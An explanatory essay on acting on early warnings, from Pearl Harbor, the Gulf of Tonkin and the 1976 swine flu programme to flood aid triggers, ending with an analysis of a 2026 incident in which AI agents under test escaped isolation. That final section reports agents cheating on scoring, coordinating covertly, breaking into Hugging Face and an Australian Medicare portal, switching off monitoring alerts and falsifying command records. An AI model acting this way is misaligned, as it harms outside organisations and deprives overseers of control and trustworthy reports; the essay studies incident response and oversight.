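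A test of this kind can also warn the enemy. This one gave little away, because a broken water plant on a dry atoll was plausible and the message did not mention Japanese plans. But the test showed only what "AF" meant. If Japan had been planting false messages about an invasion of AF, the Americans would have received the same reply. They needed other evidence to know whether the fleet was coming, and when.

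### A question nobody asked and a confirmation that misled

On the morning of the Pearl Harbor attack, one question might have exposed the misreading of a radar warning. At 7:02, army privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, working at a radar station on the northern tip of Oahu, detected an unusually large group of aircraft more than 130 miles away. They telephoned the information centre, where the only officer present was Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot on his second turn of duty there. Tyler knew that American B-17 bombers were due from California and told the men not to worry.

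The bombers were on their way from a similar direction, so the time and bearing of the contact did little to distinguish them from an enemy, but the number of aircraft could have. Twelve B-17s were due, while the radar operators thought they were seeing more than fifty aircraft, and the first Japanese wave had about 180. Lockard said it was the largest group he had seen but gave no number, and Tyler did not ask for one. Tyler also kept the news of the bombers to himself for security reasons, so the operators could not point out that his explanation did not fit what they were seeing.

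An answer would have come too late for most of the army's fighters, which were on four hours' notice. But there was still about half an hour to wake the gun crews and close watertight doors on the ships. Tyler had a reasonable explanation and checked only that the radar contact fit it. He needed to ask what the radar would show if the explanation were wrong.

In August 1964, American officials looked for a second source to confirm a reported attack in the Gulf of Tonkin, and thought they had found one. North Vietnamese torpedo boats had attacked an American destroyer, the *Maddox*, on 2 August. Two nights later the *Maddox* and another destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, reported a second attack. Within hours the commander on the scene, Captain John Herrick, cabled that freak weather effects on radar and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reports, and suggested a complete evaluation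 before any further action. But officials in Washington had intercepted North Vietnamese messages that seemed to confirm the attack, and President Johnson ordered air strikes that night. On 7 August Congress passed the resolution that he later used as authority for the war in Vietnam.

Robert Hanyok, an NSA historian, re-examined the intercepts in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* (2001), which the agency kept secret until 2005. He concluded that there had been no attack on 4 August. North Vietnam's navy had spent the night trying to salvage boats damaged two days earlier, and an intercept that Americans read as an order to attack was about the salvage. An apparent report on the night's battle combined parts of separate messages, and a mention of two lost comrades had become two lost ships. Hanyok found that analysts had left out nearly 90% of the relevant intercepts, most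 of which would have been evidence against an attack.

He thought the analysts had made honest mistakes at first and then covered them up, without orders from politicians. Johnson's advisers therefore did not know how the intelligence had been selected. The reports from the ships and the intelligence that seemed to confirm them were also not independent, because a single mistake had helped to produce both. Before the supposed battle, the *Maddox* had received a warning based on the misread intercept, so its crew were expecting torpedo boats when they looked at their radar and sonar.

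The evaluation Herrick requested could have caught this. Waiting a day or two for it would have done little harm, because the ships were undamaged and the proposed strikes were a reprisal, not a defence against an attack under way. Officers with half an hour of missile warning had much less time but checked better, partly because they could see the raw sensor data themselves.

### Matching the step to the strength of the signal

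An official who cannot finish a check before the lead time runs out can still choose how much to do. A graded response starts with cheap, reversible steps and ties each step to a stated strength of evidence. The management scholar Igor Ansoff set out an influential version in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975). He had noticed that the Arab oil embargo of 1973 surprised large companies even though forecasts of it were public, and some were on the managers' own desks. Companies waited to plan until they had information precise enough to calculate with, and by then it was too late to respond well. If they planned earlier, the information was too vague for a detailed plan.

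Ansoff's answer was to ask what a company could usefully do with the little it knew. He distinguished five states of knowledge:

1. Managers sense that some threat is coming but do not know what it is.
2. They know where it will come from, such as a new technology.
3. They know its nature, its probable seriousness and its timing.
4. They know how to respond.
5. They can estimate what the response will achieve.

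In the first state, a company can watch more closely and find out where it is vulnerable. Once it knows the source, it can also become more flexible, for example by finding second suppliers or training staff for several jobs. These measures help against many threats, so they do not require an exact forecast. Specific preparations and direct action mostly have to wait for the later states. Ansoff's scheme is a way of organising a response, not a tested result, and a company using it can monitor a threat for years and feel that it is responding.

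The action threshold gives a way to decide when to move up a step. Each step should be compared with the one below it, not with doing nothing. The threshold for moving up is

extra cost of the step ÷ extra damage it prevents

The table gives an invented example for a threat that would do damage of 100.

| Response | Total cost | Damage prevented | Worth choosing when the threat is |
|---|---|---|---|
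| Nothing | 0 | 0 | below 5% likely |
| Quiet alert | 1 | 20 | 5–17% likely |
| Partial call-up | 6 | 50 | 17–50% likely |
| Full mobilisation | 26 | 90 | over 50% likely |

A leader who considers only full mobilisation or nothing would mobilise once the probability reached 26/90, or about 29%. At 20% he would do nothing, and at 40% he would mobilise fully, though a partial call-up would be better in both cases. The middle steps therefore prevent both underreaction and overreaction. The Agranat Commission's view that Israel should have called up some reserves early in the week before the 1973 war follows the same logic.

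Reversible steps belong near the start because they keep later choices open. Steps that allow more time for the others also belong there. In June 1980, SAC started its bombers' engines less than two minutes after the first false display. The bombers had only minutes to escape if the missiles were real, and the engines were easy to shut down again. Hart and Goldwater called starting them "a prudent step", and it did not commit anyone to sending the bombers to attack.

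The American system also had three levels of conference. Duty officers used the lowest to evaluate sensor data, the next brought in the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other senior people, and the highest brought in the president. At the lowest level, there were 147 conferences about possible threats from January 1979 to June 1980, in addition to 3,703 routine ones. Four conferences reached the second level in 1979 and 1980, and none had ever reached the third.

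The Soviet Union delayed the final step even longer. Podvig explains that in peacetime its forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If an alarm came, the leadership could send a preliminary command that allowed a launch order to pass through the system. Leaders could send this command on fairly weak evidence because it did not launch anything. They would normally then wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. Waiting for explosions is a terrible way to confirm an attack, but it avoids mistaking a reflection from a cloud for one. The leaders could wait because they had built hardened silos and backup command posts years before, and they expected enough of their missiles to survive an attack.

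Small steps can still go wrong if one automatically triggers another. On 3 June 1980 the Pentagon's duty officer called a second-level conference, partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. As standard procedure required, the Pacific Command then prepared its airborne command post for takeoff, and the aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. The other side may also mistake a modest step for preparation for war. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already complained to Carter that the false alarm of the previous November was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

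After the June alarms, the armed forces changed when SAC would raise its readiness. Budura (1980), in the internal briefing paper *3/6 June False Indications*, describes a new rule that SAC would wait until NORAD expressed enough confidence in the warning or the sensors reported an attack directly. This made unnecessary alerts less likely, but it could leave the bombers less time to respond if a real warning came by an unexpected route.

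### Swine flu, 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of influenza. Tests found a virus resembling one then common in pigs, which experts linked to the 1918 pandemic. Thirteen soldiers had fallen ill with it, and blood tests suggested that a few hundred had caught it. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. No outbreak followed anywhere else. The programme began on 1 October and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The government suspended it on 16 December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis. Later studies estimated about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

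Joseph Califano, the health secretary in the next administration, asked Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg of Harvard to find out what had gone wrong. Their main criticism in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) was that the government had decided more than it had to in March. They did not fault it for taking the virus seriously. The government had to decide early whether to make vaccine, because manufacturers needed a commitment to get enough eggs to grow the virus, but it could have waited months to decide whether to inject it. David Sencer, the head of the federal Center for Disease Control, presented both decisions to Ford as a single programme, with no date or condition for reconsidering it.

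The experts had also not told President Ford how likely they thought a pandemic was. Their private estimates ran from about 2% to 20%, according to Neustadt and Fineberg, but Ford heard mainly that a pandemic was possible. He asked a panel of scientists for objections, then waited in his office for anyone who wanted to raise one privately, but nobody came.

Suppose a pandemic would do damage of 1,000, making the vaccine costs 10, and giving it costs 30. Vaccinating people beforehand prevents 80% of the damage, while storing the vaccine and using it after the next outbreak prevents 40%. On these invented figures, doing nothing is best if the probability of a pandemic is below about 2.7%, a stockpile is best between 2.7% and 7%, and immediate vaccination is best above 7%. The experts' range of probabilities is wide enough that any of the three options could be best.

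A review could then have changed the plan. If officials began by estimating a 10% chance that the virus was a pandemic one, they would have been right to plan on vaccinating everyone. Suppose they also thought that a pandemic virus had only a 30% chance of causing no further outbreak by the end of the summer. When none had appeared by then, they should have lowered their estimate to about 3%, stored the vaccine and waited.

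Sencer feared that air travel would spread a new virus faster than health workers could vaccinate the country, so a stockpile would do little good. In the example, if the stockpile prevented 10% of the damage instead of 40%, vaccinating everyone would be best at any probability above 5%. His argument was serious, and he and J. Donald Millar still defended acting on it in 2006. But it supported a particular estimate of how fast the vaccine could work, and officials could have revisited that estimate as the programme fell behind. Trials had shown that one dose was too weak for many young people, and insurers would not cover the manufacturers until Congress accepted liability in August.

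One adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked what evidence would lead the government to change its plans, but he got no clear answer. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Neustadt and Ernest May recommended asking "Alexander's question" before any such decision. The question would have been useful in 1976 even if a pandemic had come, because officials would still have needed to know what rate of side effects should make them stop vaccinating.

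### Triggers fixed in advance

An organisation can decide in advance what evidence will make it act, as well as when it will review a decision. Humanitarian agencies have tried this because money often arrives too late after a disaster warning. Forecasters began warning of a food crisis in Somalia in late 2010, but aid rose sharply only after the United Nations declared a famine in July 2011. About 258,000 people died. In forecast-based aid, an agency agrees a plan, a budget and a trigger before the season starts, and releases the money when the forecast passes the trigger.

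The United Nations used a two-step plan for flooding on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh in July 2020. A longer-range forecast triggered preparations on 4 July, and a shorter-range one triggered the release of aid on 11 July. The World Food Programme then gave more than 23,000 households 4,500 taka (about $53) each, and sent most of the money before the flood reached its peak.

In *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021), Ashley Pople and colleagues compared households that received the cash with similar households that did not, largely for administrative reasons. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later, they were eating somewhat better, had lost fewer assets and had borrowed at lower cost. The effects were mostly small, as one would expect from a $53 transfer. The households were not assigned at random, so unnoticed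 differences between the groups could explain some of the result.

This comparison is better evidence that cash helps in a flood than that early cash is better than late cash, because the other households did not get the same payment afterwards. Pople and colleagues did find some benefit from receiving the money even a day earlier. In *Anticipatory cash transfers for climate resilience* (2023), Bedru Balana and colleagues tested the timing more directly by randomly assigning households in north-eastern Nigeria to receive cash before or after the floods. Those paid early took more precautions and invested more in productive assets, but did not clearly eat better. Early payment therefore looks promising, but much of the measured benefit may come from the cash itself.

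Fixed triggers save time mainly because nobody has to win an argument or raise funds after the forecast arrives. But an agency that acts whenever a reliable forecast gives at least a 50% chance of flooding must expect no flood in up to half of cases. How much this matters depends on what the aid is worth without a flood. Suppose a payment of $50 is worth $80 to a family before a flood, $60 after one and $45 in an ordinary year. Paying early is then better than waiting to see whether a flood comes if the chance of one is more than 20%. If the aid were worth nothing without a flood, as with hired evacuation boats, the threshold would be about 71%. Agencies can therefore set a lower trigger for cash than for boats.

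A trigger can also fail to activate in a disaster. In the 2015–16 season, Malawi had drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that pays out according to a computer model. The model estimated that the drought had affected about 20,000 people, too few for a payment, while the government counted more than six million in need. The model assumed that farmers were growing a slow-ripening maize, but many had switched to a faster variety that needed rain at different times. The insurer investigated and agreed to pay about $8 million, but the money arrived only in January 2017, nine months after Malawi declared a disaster.

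In Malawi the model was wrong about the crop, but the World Bank's pandemic insurance, launched in 2017, failed to pay for an epidemic even though its data were sound. An Ebola outbreak that began in Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but the insurance paid nothing because it required at least 20 deaths in a second country. For COVID-19, its conditions included a twelve-week wait from the start of the outbreak. They were met at the end of March 2020, after the virus had spread around the world, and the insurance paid about $196 million.

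One remedy is to let a person release money when the trigger has failed, but let no one hold it back when the trigger fires. This keeps the automatic payment fast, and if the plan sets a deadline for deciding on exceptions, a family need not wait nine months. Someone must still notice the failure, and there must be a reserve to pay from. Agencies can also test a trigger against past disasters before they adopt it, which is practical for a river that floods every few years but not for a new virus. An enemy is a further difficulty because he can prepare an attack that stays below the trigger if he learns what it is.

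## From alert to action: OpenAI's monitoring alerts before the Hugging Face breach

A trigger is useful only if someone has the duty and authority to act when it fires. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff received several warnings that AI agents were getting out of the company's test environment. (Agents are AI models that work through tasks by themselves, using tools such as a command line.) The agents later broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

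OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do at their best, and relied on isolation to prevent harm. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, some of which may be impossible, and many agents looked for ways to cheat. They left one another messages on an internal software service, reached the internet, and entered Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

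### Six warnings in eight weeks

OpenAI described the sequence in a technical report in August 2026.

| Date | What the warning showed | Who saw it | What they did | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | The report describes no response | How many agents were involved |
| 27 June | Scanning of the internal network, traced to ExploitGym agents that were exchanging messages | On-call responders | Investigated, and advised that the run need not stop | That agents had gained administrator access a day earlier |
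| 4–5 July | The software service failed, and an alert led to signs of a break-in | Incident responders and their leaders | Took the service offline, rebuilt it, and resumed testing on 7 July | What the messages meant, and whether agents had another way out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | OpenAI, as a customer | Asked the next day whether its own data was affected | Who was responsible |
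| 19 July | Unusual activity by internal accounts | Security responders | Investigated and began stopping the tests | Any connection with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | Responders at both companies | Blocked the tests and announced OpenAI's role on 21 July | The full extent of the damage |

The first warning came about six weeks before the breach, the second two weeks before, and the third less than six days before. OpenAI therefore had enough time to respond even if it moved slowly, and much more time than it needed to stop a test.

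### What each warning justified

In late May, a reasonable reader could have inferred that the isolation was unreliable, but not that agents would attack another company. Telling the security team and searching the service for more messages would have taken little effort. OpenAI's report does not name the team that saw the activity or record whether anyone had a duty to pass it on.

The decision of 27 June is harder to defend, because the responders had also found agents using the service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. This was direct evidence that the isolation had failed, whatever had caused the scanning. The scanning alone was weak evidence, because a hacking test can be expected to set off tools that look for hacking.

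Pausing the run would have been easy to reverse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause does 1 unit of harm, a break-in at another company does 200, and a pause with a proper inspection prevents half of that damage. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 1%. Someone who had just learned that agents in a hacking test were no longer isolated would have needed a good reason to put the chance lower than that. The on-call staff gave advice, but it is unclear whether they could have stopped the run themselves. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause such work, which suggests that staff lacked a clear rule.

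OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials and reported a flaw to the software's developer on 6 July. One team had seen some of the messages in May and on-call staff had found others in June, but the leaders in charge did not understand their importance. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests. The fixes seemed to work at first, since three attempts to reach the internet failed on 6 July, but another attempt succeeded just after midnight on 8 July.

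OpenAI had preserved the old service's storage, so it could have kept testing paused until someone had read the agents' messages. Lack of authority was less of a problem here, because the company had shut down the service and approved the return to testing itself. It needed a condition for restarting that covered the agents' behaviour as well as the software.

Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July meant little to someone who knew nothing of these events, since Hugging Face has many users and an outside criminal was a plausible culprit. Someone who knew about the earlier alerts would have had much better grounds to search OpenAI's network records for traffic to Hugging Face. The connection looks more obvious in hindsight than it was, but few other customers had just found agents breaking into their own servers. The search would have been a small task for the security team, which already had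 a reason to contact Hugging Face.

The alert of 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents took control of a server and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An immediate pause would have prevented much of this, even if nobody yet suspected a link with Hugging Face. The next day the two companies compared evidence, and each had part of the explanation. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found, and its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

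### Detecting, connecting and acting

The clearest failure to detect came between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but they did not run on these tests. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, so a monitor would have had explicit evidence.

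From late May to 16 July, OpenAI mainly failed to connect what different people knew. On 27 June it also failed to act on what its responders had already found, but that probably mattered less. Stopping one run in June would not by itself have prevented the attack, because agents found a new way out within days of the July repair. A pause would have helped only if it had led someone to ask why agents were cooperating and what else they could reach.

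OpenAI's own judgment differs slightly between two documents. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary issued with the report, says they "should have". "Should have" is fairer for 27 June, when responders already knew that agents were communicating. For late May, the evidence more clearly supports a duty to report the problem than a duty to stop all testing.

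Outside critics have focused on these early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* emphasises how much OpenAI knew in May, and CyberScoop notes that OpenAI took the service offline only after an outage. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in both monitoring and governance. These criticisms rely largely on facts that OpenAI disclosed.

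### What rests on OpenAI's word

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted.

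Their evidence independently supports the account of what the agents did from 8 to 13 July. It does not cover how staff handled the warnings, because OpenAI's investigation and planned reforms were outside their scope. They also did not see or check the company's report before publication. The May observation, the advice of 27 June and the leaders' ignorance on 5 July therefore rest on OpenAI's account. These admissions are more credible because they are embarrassing, but OpenAI chose which details to include. For example, the 16-event timeline in its summary omits the 27 June alert, which the full report describes.

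Agent transcripts cannot show why an engineer let a test continue. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for wider access in such investigations, including staff interviews and complete transcripts. Interviews would help most here because they could establish who told whom about the messages and what the on-call staff believed they were allowed to do.

### A pause unless the alert is false

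OpenAI announced several changes in August. It aims for automated monitors to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity themselves. In August, the company was still building a system to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

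Under the rule, a run with a severe alert should now stop unless someone shows that the alert is false, rather than continue by default as runs did in June. On 19 July, a pause within 30 minutes of the alert would have come about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

The time limit for unexplained alerts might not have changed the decision of 27 June, because the responders had found the source of that alert. Their mistake was to treat a real breach of isolation as acceptable. OpenAI is also developing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. In June, that list would have been more useful than the time limit, because the responders had already found such coordination.

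False alarms could make the rule do more harm than good. Suppose the monitors raise 1,000 severe alerts in a year, five of which precede a real break-in, and the invented losses are the same as before. Pausing for every alert causes losses of 1,000 and prevents losses of 500. Now suppose responders can dismiss 80% of the false alarms within 30 minutes, but also wrongly dismiss one of the five real alerts. They pause 203 times, which causes losses of 203 and prevents losses of 400. If they can dismiss only half of the false alarms, they pause about 500 times, and the pauses cause more losses than they prevent.

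The half-hour check therefore makes such a sensitive alarm practical, but a tired responder may dismiss a real threat during it. Repeated false alarms can slow people's responses, as they did among hospital nurses. OpenAI could reduce the burden by letting staff pause a single agent or test instead of a whole research programme, and it is building tools to do this.

Acting late also disrupted OpenAI's work. After the breach, the company stopped all work with the research model, paused some training of models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It acknowledged significant costs and delays. A day's pause in June would have been much less disruptive, although OpenAI must also take into account the pauses for alerts that reveal no problem.

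### How the new alerts have worked

The first evidence comes from a replay described in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI ran the recorded July activity through its expanded monitoring, which raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This shows that the system can recognise an attack OpenAI has already studied. But OpenAI had improved the monitors specifically to find this kind of behaviour for its retrospective review, so the replay may overstate how well the system works. Replaying one known attack also can't show how often the monitors would raise false alarms in ordinary work.

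A real incident in September is better evidence. During training, another model reached the internet from a restricted environment. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That is far faster than in July, and well within OpenAI's target. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which dates the escape to 20 September, reports that a kill switch failed, which makes fast detection less useful.

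OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layers of monitoring the company had in place by late October. The first looks for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, and later ones use other AI models to review its reasoning and investigate what it did. People handle the cases that may need intervention. Because most of these layers examine the same agent's activity, agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources.

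The monitored agents may also interfere with the evidence. In October, Ghaffary (2026) reported in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI's agents had weakened and switched off monitoring alerts during two internal coding tasks. OpenAI had no satisfactory explanation and was assessing whether its models had a wider tendency to avoid monitoring. Wijk and colleagues had found small falsified records of commands in about 7% of the July transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its monitors. The two findings may concern different records, but an absence of alerts is reassuring only if the agents could not have switched them off.

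### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched its older records for similar behaviour and found that an agent had broken into an Australian government website in June. The agent was researching medical spending when it entered a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It obtained both public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the government considered the impact relatively minor.

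Documents released in parliament in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes, give the dates in Australian time:

- **19 June:** the agent enters the portal.
- **12 August:** by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia provides for tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September:** the agency's security staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
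- **15 September:** the agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline.
- **19 September:** the prime minister's office learns of the breach.

OpenAI thus waited at least 29 days after identifying the incident. It told the Australian government that it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay and the use of a public mailbox.

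Investigating before giving notice can prevent a report that names the wrong website or exaggerates the damage, which may waste the recipient's time. By September OpenAI could at least say it had found no sign of access to patient records. But only Services Australia could take the portal offline or search its own logs, and in the meantime anyone else who found the flaw could exploit it. An early message could have identified the portal, described what OpenAI suspected and listed what it had yet to check. Both organisations could then have kept investigating, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did on 20 July.

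OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later accepted this argument. At an Australian parliamentary hearing in October, he said the company had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents.

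Services Australia was also slow to act on incomplete information. It took the portal offline only after confirming the flaw, more than five days after the email arrived. The matter was less urgent because there was no sign of continuing access, but taking a statistics website offline for a few days as a precaution causes fairly little disruption. The agency's security chief said in a text message to someone in the responsible minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement.

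His request shows why private notice and public disclosure need separate deadlines. An affected organisation may need to know at once, but publishing details before it has repaired a flaw could help other attackers. Public disclosure still needs a deadline, or a company can keep an embarrassing incident quiet. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki in an earlier incident, which the company confirmed only after Reuters revealed it. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome it. Anthropic's head of safeguards said his company would already notify the Australian authorities within days of detecting such an incident, or sooner.
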